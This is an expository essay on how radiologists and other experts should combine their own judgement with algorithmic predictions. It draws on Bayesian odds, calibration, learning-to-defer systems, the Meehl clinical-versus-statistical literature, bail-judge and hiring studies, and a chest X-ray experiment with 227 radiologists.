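The override test applies to a whole class of cases. For a single patient, Bayes' rule gives the probability to act on. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds after her signal = odds from the model × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the radiologist's signal occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence raises or lowers the log-odds. The rule is correct even for signals that depend on each other, provided she takes the ratio among patients with the same model score, P(s | D, m) / P(s | no D, m).

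Suppose the model gives a patient a 10% chance of disease, which is odds of 0.111, and a missed case does twice as much harm as a false alarm. Follow-up is then justified only if the odds of disease exceed 0.5, and the model's score alone is well short of that.

The radiologist then finds an old scan from another hospital on which the spot is absent. Suppose that, among patients with this score, such a finding is six times as common in those with the disease. The odds of disease rise to 0.67, a probability of 40%, and she should override the model and order the follow-up. Disease is still less likely than not, so she would have left the patient alone if a missed case and an unnecessary follow-up were equally bad.

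Suppose instead that she has no old scan but notices a faint shadow beside the spot. Across all patients, shadows like this may also be six times as common in those with the disease. But the model's score was computed from the same image, and the shadow has already affected it. Among patients scored at 10%, the shadow may be only 1.2 times as common in those with the disease, which gives odds of 0.13. She should defer to the model, because its score already reflects nearly all the evidence the shadow provides.

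| Added to the model's 10% | Multiplier | Odds | Probability | Follow up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.11 | 10% | No |
| Old scan the model never received | 6 | 0.67 | 40% | Yes |
| Shadow already reflected in the score | 1.2 | 0.13 | 12% | No |
| Prevalence of 20% instead of 5% | 4.75 | 0.53 | 35% | Yes |

The last row depends on how common the disease is where the radiologist works, not on private information about the patient. Suppose developers calibrated the model where 5% of patients were ill, and the radiologist works where 20% are. The odds of disease before any scan rise from 0.053 to 0.25, a factor of 4.75. If nothing else changes, the model's odds for every patient should rise by the same factor, and the decision in this row flips. Ignoring the difference in prevalence is a form of the base rate fallacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*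 covers as a mistake people make with evidence at trial. But if the hospital has already recalibrated the software on its own patients, a radiologist who raises the score again because "we see a lot of disease here" counts the prevalence twice.

### Free information and double counting

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower a person's expected utility if she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. She can always do what she would have done without the information, and she changes her action only when her updated probabilities favor a different one. The total evidence view is therefore right about an ideal reasoner, who can't raise her expected utility by ignoring her own reading.

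The theorem calculates expected utility from the person's own probabilities, so if these are wrong, she may do worse with the information than without it. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% probability of disease, and 100 of them are ill. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 2. If the department follows up nobody, it misses all 100 cases, a loss of 200. Suppose also that the old-scan finding occurs in 60 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Following up only those 150 patients reduces the loss to 170, with 90 from the false alarms and 80 from the 40 cases still missed.

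Suppose instead that the shadow occurs in 48 of the ill patients and 360 of the healthy ones, a ratio of 1.2. A radiologist who knows this ignores the shadow, and the loss stays at 200. If she gives the shadow the ratio of 6 that it has across all patients, she follows up all 408 patients who have it. The loss is then 360 from false alarms and 104 from missed cases, a total of 464, which is more than twice what it would be if she never looked at the scan.

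The best argument for preemption from probability theory is that a person who can't tell new evidence from evidence the model has already used may do better under a rule that forbids her to use either. Experiments are needed to show how radiologists actually weigh their own judgement against the model's.

Software that combines human and machine judgements can also count the same evidence twice. Kerrigan and colleagues' method uses Bayes' rule to combine a model's probabilities with a person's answer, based on a table of how often that person mistakes each category for another. It assumes that the person's answer is independent of the model's output given the true category. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if the model already extracts all the information in an image, adding an informative human answer makes the combined probabilities wrong, because the method treats that answer as new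 evidence.

They tested this on 28,997 classifications of everyday photographs by 145 people, varying how well calibrated the classifier was. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined result. For photographs of skin lesions, they simulated the human reader. When this reader had only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's position, the combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated classifier. Combined accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated classifier when the reader was a copy of the classifier. No dermatologist took part, so the results illustrate the mathematics and don't show how much evidence dermatologists and models share. They favor giving the human reader information that the model lacks over asking for a second opinion on the same image.

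Nalisnick and colleagues also show that combining a model's score with a single answer from a person generally loses some of what the person knew. If a radiologist answers only "normal", her answer doesn't show whether she was sure or nearly called the scan abnormal. A department combining readings would keep more of this information by asking her for a probability, or for the finding that worried her.

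### Why average calibration is not enough

A model can be well calibrated on average and wrong for a group that the radiologist can easily identify. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of disease, and 200 of them have it. Among the 250 who have had cancer before, 125 have the disease, or 50%. Among the other 750, 75 have it, or 10%. At the one-third threshold used above, a department that relies on the score follows up none of the 1,000 patients, although it should follow up the 250. A history of cancer multiplies the odds of disease by four here, so it acts as the radiologist's private information, and the hospital sees its effect as a calibration failure in a subgroup.

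At the other extreme, a calibrated score may be useless. If 5% of a hospital's patients are ill, software that gives every patient a 5% chance of being ill is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC is 0.5, and any finding on the scan would improve on it.

Nalisnick and colleagues sort patients into groups and call a predictor calibrated if it gives each patient the average risk of his or her group. If a single group contains everyone, the calibrated predictor gives every patient the base rate, which is useless. As the groups get smaller, its probabilities approach the best that anyone could get from the available data. A radiologist therefore learns little from being told that an algorithm is calibrated unless she also knows which groups it was checked on.

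Checking calibration by age, sex and scanner type may not be enough for the radiologist. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, cited by Nalisnick and colleagues, conclude that a model meant to assist someone who has information it lacks should also be calibrated within each level of that person's confidence. Among scans scored at 10%, about 10% should be abnormal both when the radiologist is confident that the scan is normal and when she is worried. A model that passed this check would meet the condition for full deference, at least as far as her confidence captures what she knows. To run the check, a hospital has to record how confident its radiologists were before they saw the score.

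### The no-free-lunch theorem

A hospital cannot safely avoid collecting such data by choosing a rule in advance, such as averaging the radiologist's and the model's probabilities or going with whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe, even if the radiologist and the model are both well calibrated.

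The theorem applies to two or more agents who each give a calibrated probability for a yes/no question. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that takes these probabilities and returns yes or no. A strategy is reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. This is a weak requirement, since collaboration is meant to beat the best agent. A strategy is non-collaborative if it always goes with the same agent, except when there is a tie or another agent is completely certain. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

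A small example shows how a rule can fail. A radiologist and a model each give either 20% or 60% to 200 scans:

| Radiologist | Model | Scans | Scans with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 20% | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Of the 50 scans to which the radiologist gives 60%, 30 show disease, and of the 150 to which she gives 20%, 30 do. The same is true of the model. If each calls a scan positive when the probability is above 50%, each is right on 150 of the 200 scans, or 75%. Averaging their probabilities gives 40% when they disagree, so this rule calls all 60 of those scans normal, and every one is abnormal. It also calls the 20 scans in the last row positive, and they are all normal. Its accuracy is 60%, worse than either reader's. Going with the more confident reader gives the same result, because 20%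 is further from 50% than 60% is.

The radiologist's 20% is correct across all the scans she gives it to, but badly wrong among those to which the model gives 60%. Peng and colleagues identify this as the general difficulty, since a calibrated probability may not stay calibrated once we know the other party's. Their proof uses the same idea. If a strategy doesn't always follow the same agent, then for each agent there is some combination of probabilities on which the strategy goes against that agent. The proof constructs a setting for each agent in which this is a mistake, then joins the settings so that the strategy does worse than every agent.

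My example is contrived, and so are theirs. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. A hospital that has some reason to think its radiologists and its model make unrelated errors may do well by averaging. The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on both being well calibrated. Anyone who had the whole table above could be right on all 200 scans by calling a scan abnormal exactly when the two readers disagree. The theorem also doesn't conflict with Good's, because Good's reasoner knows how the two readings vary together with the truth, and the strategies in Peng and colleagues' theorem don't use that information.

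Peng and colleagues allow one exception. If a calibrated agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, nothing the other agent knows can change it, so following the certain agent is always safe. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This resembles Lackey's policy of following an authority unless one is sure that it is wrong, and it would cover the rare decisive facts that psychologists discuss as the broken-leg problem. But the party overriding has to be completely sure, and Peng and colleagues note that even 95% isn't enough for a guarantee. A radiologist who is wrong one time in 20 when she feels certain is only 95% sure in the relevant sense.

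### Software that learns which cases to hand over

Peng and colleagues find that successful methods for combining judgements either rely on independent errors, as when many jurors vote separately, or learn from data how the parties' judgements relate to each other and to the truth. They recommend learning from data because a hospital can't make a radiologist and a model err independently.

Researchers have worked for some years on "learning to defer", in which software either gives a verdict or passes the case to a human, who then decides alone. The radiologist doesn't have to settle a disagreement with the software, because she reads only the scans it passes to her.

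In an older approach, a model passes cases to a human when its confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed in *Predict Responsibly* that this is optimal only if the human is equally good at every case. Suppose a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. The older approach would pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, it is better to use the model's prediction despite its low confidence. Their system therefore learns the weaknesses of both the human and the model. It treats the human as a fixed black box who may have information the model lacks. They tested it on partly synthetic data because real decision records were hard to obtain.

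*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the optimal rule when all errors are equally bad. The software should hand a case to the expert when, given the data available to the software, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable diagnosis. If the model gives a 90% probability that a scan is normal, and the radiologist is right on 93% of scans like it, the scan should go to her.

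They also devised a way to train the classifier and the handover rule together, which leads to the optimal rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. Joint training matters most when the model has limited capacity, because that capacity can then be used for cases the expert finds difficult. The method requires a sample of cases with the correct answer and the expert's decision for each. Their chest X-ray test used synthetic experts.

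A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that works around this by using only the confidence score of an existing model. Its developers take past cases for which they have the score, the clinicians' verdict and the truth, established by biopsy for cancer or a laboratory test for tuberculosis. They estimate whether the model or the clinicians did better at each level of the score, smoothing the estimates because cancers are rare. For a new scan, CoDoC keeps the model's verdict if the score falls where the model did better, and otherwise sends the scan to the clinicians.

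The main test used mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. The usual British process, with two readers and an arbitrator when needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC referred only some scans to that process, sensitivity was 68.3%, specificity was 96.9%, and the clinical workload fell by 66%. The reported fall in false positives was 25%, although the specificities imply about 20%. On one of two American collections, CoDoC had a specificity of 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, at the same sensitivity of 96.7%. That sensitivity is based on only about 30 women with cancer.

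For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on both the clinicians and the software for three of five commercial products. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no handover rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly. A hospital can therefore have an accurate model and competent radiologists and still have no useful way to divide the work between them by score. All the results come from stored scans and past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical.

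Handing over the cases a system is least confident about does not always improve its accuracy on the rest. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy on the cases a system keeps rises steadily with the cut-off only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. On film ratings split by date, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings broke this condition as often as chance did, because plentiful data can still be out of date. A hospital can test the condition on its own recent cases before relying on a cut-off.

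### What the handover rule cannot observe

A handover rule is applied before the radiologist opens the case, so it can't use information that only she has. Suppose the model is 85% accurate on a type of scan. The radiologist is 95% accurate when she has an old scan for comparison and 70% when she doesn't, and half the patients have one. Her average is 82.5%, so the rule assigns every case to the model and the department achieves 85%. If the rule could use whether each patient had an old scan, the department would achieve 90%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss disappears only if the radiologist's private information never changes whether she or the model is more accurate.

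In this example, the hospital could solve the problem by telling the software whether an old scan exists. But Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rule must be detailed enough to identify every type of case where the human does better, which gets harder as her expertise becomes more fine-grained. Software that could predict her judgement in every case could replace her.

Most of these methods also assume that the radiologist's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases she receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They ran three handover methods on chest X-rays, using a training set in which only 3.21% of scans showed a collapsed lung. When the software handed over 10% of all scans, these included between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare in the test set, it would be about four to five times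 as common in the radiologist's scans as in scans overall. She would then misjudge how often to expect it, as in the prevalence example.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mixture. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants expected a mixture and began to doubt long runs of the same answer. The effect may differ in size for radiologists, who are experts and are used to long runs of normal scans. Still, a hospital that estimates its radiologists' accuracy from ordinary worklists can't assume that they will be equally accurate on the selected cases.

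People's answers may depend on what they see on the screen. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, point out that many theoretical models ignore this. They cite an experiment in which people did better when they were told that the software had passed them the case but were not shown its prediction. Their method chooses both when to ask a human and what to display. It matched or beat the alternatives they tested, including on records of radiologists working with AI.

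A radiologist's accuracy also varies over the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The optimal rule therefore compares the model's accuracy with the radiologist's current accuracy, so a scan that should go to her at eight might stay with the model at noon. The paper's system estimates her current accuracy from whether her recent answers were right. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it did better than standard methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech.

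Mou and colleagues also tested late and missing feedback, which would be a serious problem in screening. Establishing who had cancer in the British mammography data took 39 months of follow-up, but a system that adjusts to a radiologist's tiredness would need some indication of her mistakes within hours.

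## Records of formulas against experts, and of experts who override

Few hospitals know whether their radiologists are right in more than half of the cases where they override an algorithm. Psychologists and economists have collected better records in other fields. They first compared experts with formulas, and later followed experts who could reject a formula's advice.

### Meehl, Dawes and the 136 studies

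In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book comparing two ways of making predictions from the facts collected about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical method, a formula or table turns them into a prediction. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with convincing psychologists that the choice between the two needed study. About 20 comparisons existed when the book came out, and in all but one of them the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that a much larger set of studies almost always gave the same result.

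Many psychologists thought the comparison was misconceived. Gordon Allport had argued in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. A radiologist who says that her patient is not an average makes much the same objection. The objection matters in practice only if somebody can tell which delinquents, or which patients, differ from the rest. If nobody can, going by the 80% will lead to fewer mistakes over many cases than going by hunches.

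Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, showed that even crude formulas could predict better than experts. His formulas were improper linear models, meaning that their weights weren't chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible. His *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) discussed "bootstrapping" models, which a statistician fits to an expert's past predictions rather than to the outcomes. These models predicted outcomes better than the experts they imitated. The usual explanation is that a formula applies the expert's policy consistently, while the expert doesn't. Even random weights did better than the experts, provided that each variable counted in the right direction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reported that equal weights also work well.

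Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of a rule that classifies couples as happy or unhappy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. In a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the reverse, so the rule classified 40 of 42 couples correctly. The sample is tiny, and nobody tested the rule against marriage counselors. But the example shows that the expertise went into choosing the two variables.

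*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. By the count Grove and Meehl used, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were close. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5%, although 8 out of 136 is closer to 6%.

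### What the formulas and the experts were given

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl thought this advantage, together with chance, explained the experts' eight wins and had probably helped them to many of their ties. In theory, extra information can only help someone who uses it correctly, but the experts still seldom won. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. An interview probably supplies some useful facts and many vivid ones that predict nothing.

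In the older studies, people had to gather the information for the formulas by counting arrests, scoring tests or deciding whether a patient was delusional. An image model both extracts the information and combines it, so those studies can't show whether software detects nodules better than a radiologist does. They are more relevant to the later step, when the radiologist has to combine a score, an old scan and a referral letter in her head.

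An expert could also read the whole formula. If it used only age, diagnosis and number of earlier admissions, she knew it left out the patient's new job. A radiologist usually can't check her model this way, so she has a harder time than Meehl's clinicians did telling whether the model already used the information behind her reason to override it.

The predictions were often about distant and uncertain events, such as relapse or success in graduate school, and the experts may have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Feedback matters even for amateurs. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* revisits an experiment by Dressel and Farid. In that experiment, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The later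 paper reproduced this near-tie under similar conditions, but the algorithms did better than the participants when participants were no longer told after each answer whether they had been right. Radiologists fall between these conditions, because they may see a biopsy result within days but can wait years to learn about a cancer they missed, or never learn of it.

Most of the older studies also compared a formula with an expert working alone. They can help a hospital choose between the two, but they don't show how well an expert does when she sees the formula's answer and may reject it.

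### The broken leg

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this literature that experts would sometimes do better to accept the result of a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to work out. Meehl himself described the obvious exception. A sociologist has a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but she then learns that he has just broken his leg. She should drop the formula's prediction, because a leg cast would have kept him home in 1954, whatever his age and tastes.

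A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is too rare for the formula to include, anyone can verify it, and it nearly settles the question. In radiology, a comparable fact might be that the images belong to another patient, or that a "nodule" is a metal clip recorded in the notes of an earlier operation. A radiologist's feeling that a shadow looks benign has none of these features.

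Experts can override a formula too often because they can always find something unusual about a case. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 10 of its 100 mistakes involve a real broken leg. An expert spots all 10, but also overrides the formula in 40 other cases because of facts that only seem decisive. If the formula does as well in those 40 as in the remaining cases, it was right in about 36 of them. She has corrected 14 mistakes and made 36 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 122. With more than about 12 such mistaken exceptions, she does worse than the formula alone. If she remembers the 10 real broken legs, she may still be confident that she is good at spotting exceptions.

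### Outcomes that nobody observes

To find out whether real experts make this mistake, a researcher needs to know what would have happened under the decision they rejected, but often nobody knows. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have returned to court. A doctor doesn't get the result of a test she didn't order, and a firm can't observe the work of an applicant it turned down. Outcomes are visible only for the people the expert chose to release, test or hire, which is known as the selective labels problem.

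Leaving out cases whose outcomes are unknown can mislead. Suppose a judge detains young men who seem drunk or aggressive and releases the others. Few of those she releases commit crimes, so a model trained on them may rate young men in general as low risk and recommend releasing the aggressive ones too. A similar problem arises when radiologists dismiss a mark and order no follow-up, although a cancer may still become apparent later.

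*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares a model with New York City judges, who decide whether defendants may go home before trial. No one knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so one of the paper's methods uses differences in leniency between judges, who are assigned cases largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The model selects the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, and the known outcomes of the remaining 80 are compared with those of the stricter judge's 80. The method assumes that the two judges saw similar defendants, and it can only test a model that detains more people than the lenient judge did.

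In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or reduced the jail population by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, which is what bail judges are supposed to predict under New York law. The study is a modern version of Meehl's comparison, with a better method and a much larger sample, but it provides little evidence about overrides because the judges had not seen the model's scores.

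### Judges who could override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who did see a score, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for items such as age and earlier convictions to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of being arrested again. It recommends detention if the second score is 6. The jurisdiction had tested the tool on local defendants, and it predicted misconduct about as well as a much more complex machine-learning model. Judges also received information that the tool did not use, including a description of the charges and an officer's notes on issues such as mental illness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

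A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the second kind of override tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

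To do this, the researchers had to estimate what defendants whom judges had detained would have done if released. Within each shift, judges received cases more or less at random. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend to a judge who released all defendants below that score. The estimate is an extrapolation, but several other ways of making it gave similar results. Without the random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

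With it, they estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points, and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random, with a standard error of 14.1 points. Overall, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have misbehaved, which would mean that the detained defendants were safer on average than the released ones. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot.

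Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges were trying to prevent violent crime and didn't much care about missed court dates. By that measure, 91% of the judges did worse than the tool.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool, so some people can recognize a broken-leg case. Their success doesn't seem to be luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Skill was not related to how often judges overrode the tool or to their years of experience. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group, and no other characteristic was clearly related to skill.

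That group is loosely defined as every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a stricter definition. They were imprecise even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each, so a hospital that audits one radiologist's overrides for a few months shouldn't expect a clear answer about whether she does better than the algorithm.

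The more skilled and less skilled judges used the information in the tool similarly and overrode it for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the tool didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges put greater weight on mental health, drug use and money when they set bail, while the less skilled put greater weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. These are false broken legs of the kind Meehl's example warns about, because each is vivid but predicts very little.

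A recommendation can also change how risky a decision is for the person who makes it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases a defendant on the tool's advice has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. A radiologist who follows a model may likewise be protecting herself, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that she finds the model convincing.

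### Heart attacks and hiring

Emergency doctors see the patient before deciding, whereas bail judges rarely meet the defendant. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) examined how these doctors choose whom to test for a heart attack. It compared their choices with the predictions of a model trained to identify which patients a test would show to need treatment. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and those tests were seldom useful. They also failed to test many patients whom it rated high-risk.

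When a doctor leaves a high-risk patient untested, there is no test result to show whether the doctor might have had a good reason. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to these patients afterwards, and found that many had serious heart problems or died. High-risk patients also did better when they happened to arrive on a hospital shift that tested more, which suggests that the doctors had been wrong to leave such patients untested. The doctors seem to have used too simple a picture of risk and relied too heavily on obvious symptoms such as chest pain. They also ordered tests for patients who didn't need them, so simply telling them to test less would reduce unnecessary tests but leave more high-risk patients untested.

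These doctors did not have the model's advice. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of behavior closer to overriding, although the advice came from written guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, could not be justified by any measurable difference in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more. Departing from guidelines may therefore reflect either error or expertise, and telling which requires looking at outcomes.

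In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overrode the ratings more often hired workers who left sooner.

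The researchers could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers' overall results instead of judging each exception. They also found that green applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired later stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired first. The managers may have cared about something other than how long workers stay, such as how good they are at the job, but the researchers found no sign that exceptions improved productivity.

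### Why people reject formulas, and when they prefer them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) offers one explanation for why people are so attached to overriding algorithms, even if overrides usually make decisions worse. In five experiments, participants chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the algorithm's forecasts alongside the correct answers were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

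In later experiments, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A department could apply this finding by letting radiologists move a model's probability within a narrow range, which would limit the harm when they wrongly judge a case to be an exception to the model. The limit would also keep them from fully correcting the model when a case really is an exception, so the rule would need to allow larger changes based on facts that a colleague can verify.

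Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* warns that overconfidence in the algorithm can also make forecasts worse, in a setting where models and people forecast about equally well. People who forecast accurately were also better at detecting when the model would help.

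The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments appeared after people had. The preference for algorithms was also weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between an algorithm's and another person's. A radiologist sees her software make mistakes every week and compares its readings with her own. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who make forecasts for a living. They relied less on the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

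## An experiment with 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray model

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read the same chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions. This comparison isn't possible with the records of bail judges and hiring managers, who decide each case only once. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The experiment also measured how they combined the model's evidence with their own, which offers a more specific explanation for this result than distrust of algorithms.

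### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 324 past cases from Stanford's health system. A Stanford team had trained the model, CheXpert, on 224,316 chest X-rays and published it in 2019. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each condition on a list.

The researchers showed every radiologist the X-ray and separately varied whether she also saw the model's probabilities and whether she saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results). The resulting four conditions let them measure the value of the model's advice separately from the value of information that the model lacked.

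The private information in this experiment was fairly weak. Some notes gave only a word, such as "Trauma". None of the patients had an earlier chest X-ray, so the radiologists could not compare the image with an old one. In practice, that comparison may be a radiologist's best reason to override a model.

For each condition, the radiologist moved a slider to give a probability and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area where the lung should contain air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal appearance of the heart or the space around it).

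The researchers divided the radiologists among three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| Repeats after a break | 33 | 60 cases, each in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| Predictions second | 35 | 50 cases without predictions, then the same 50 with them |

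Repeating a case lets the researchers compare a radiologist with herself, but she may remember what the model predicted the first time. In the arrangement with breaks, a prediction shown in one session had no detectable effect on readings in the next. The arrangement that shows predictions second avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of a second look. The main results were similar in all three arrangements.

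Before the experiment, participants read about the model's performance, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had already used AI tools for radiology. At the end, only 16% thought the model was inaccurate.

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues did not use patients' later records as the reference standard because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and the tests that do exist raise the selective labels problem.

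### More accurate than most radiologists, by the panel's standard

The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The researchers also statistically combined the model's score with the probability a radiologist gave after seeing the patient's history but not the model's prediction. This combination had an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists' readings must have contained some information that the model's score lacked.

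The 78% depends heavily on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the pooled readings of the other participants who had seen the history, the model did better than only 43% of radiologists. The two standards disagree on only 11% of judgements, but that is enough to move the model from well above the median radiologist to slightly below. Neither standard is clearly the right one. The panel members are more specialised, but there are only five of them. The participants' standard averages about 16 readings per case, but it may favour radiologists because it reflects habits they share.

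The model's rank among radiologists also varied by medical condition. It did better than 89% of radiologists at recognising atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air, but better than only 43% at recognising pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. A radiologist who knows only that the model is more accurate than most of her colleagues could be right to defer to it about atelectasis but wrong to defer to it about pneumothorax on the same X-ray.

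### What changed when radiologists saw the predictions

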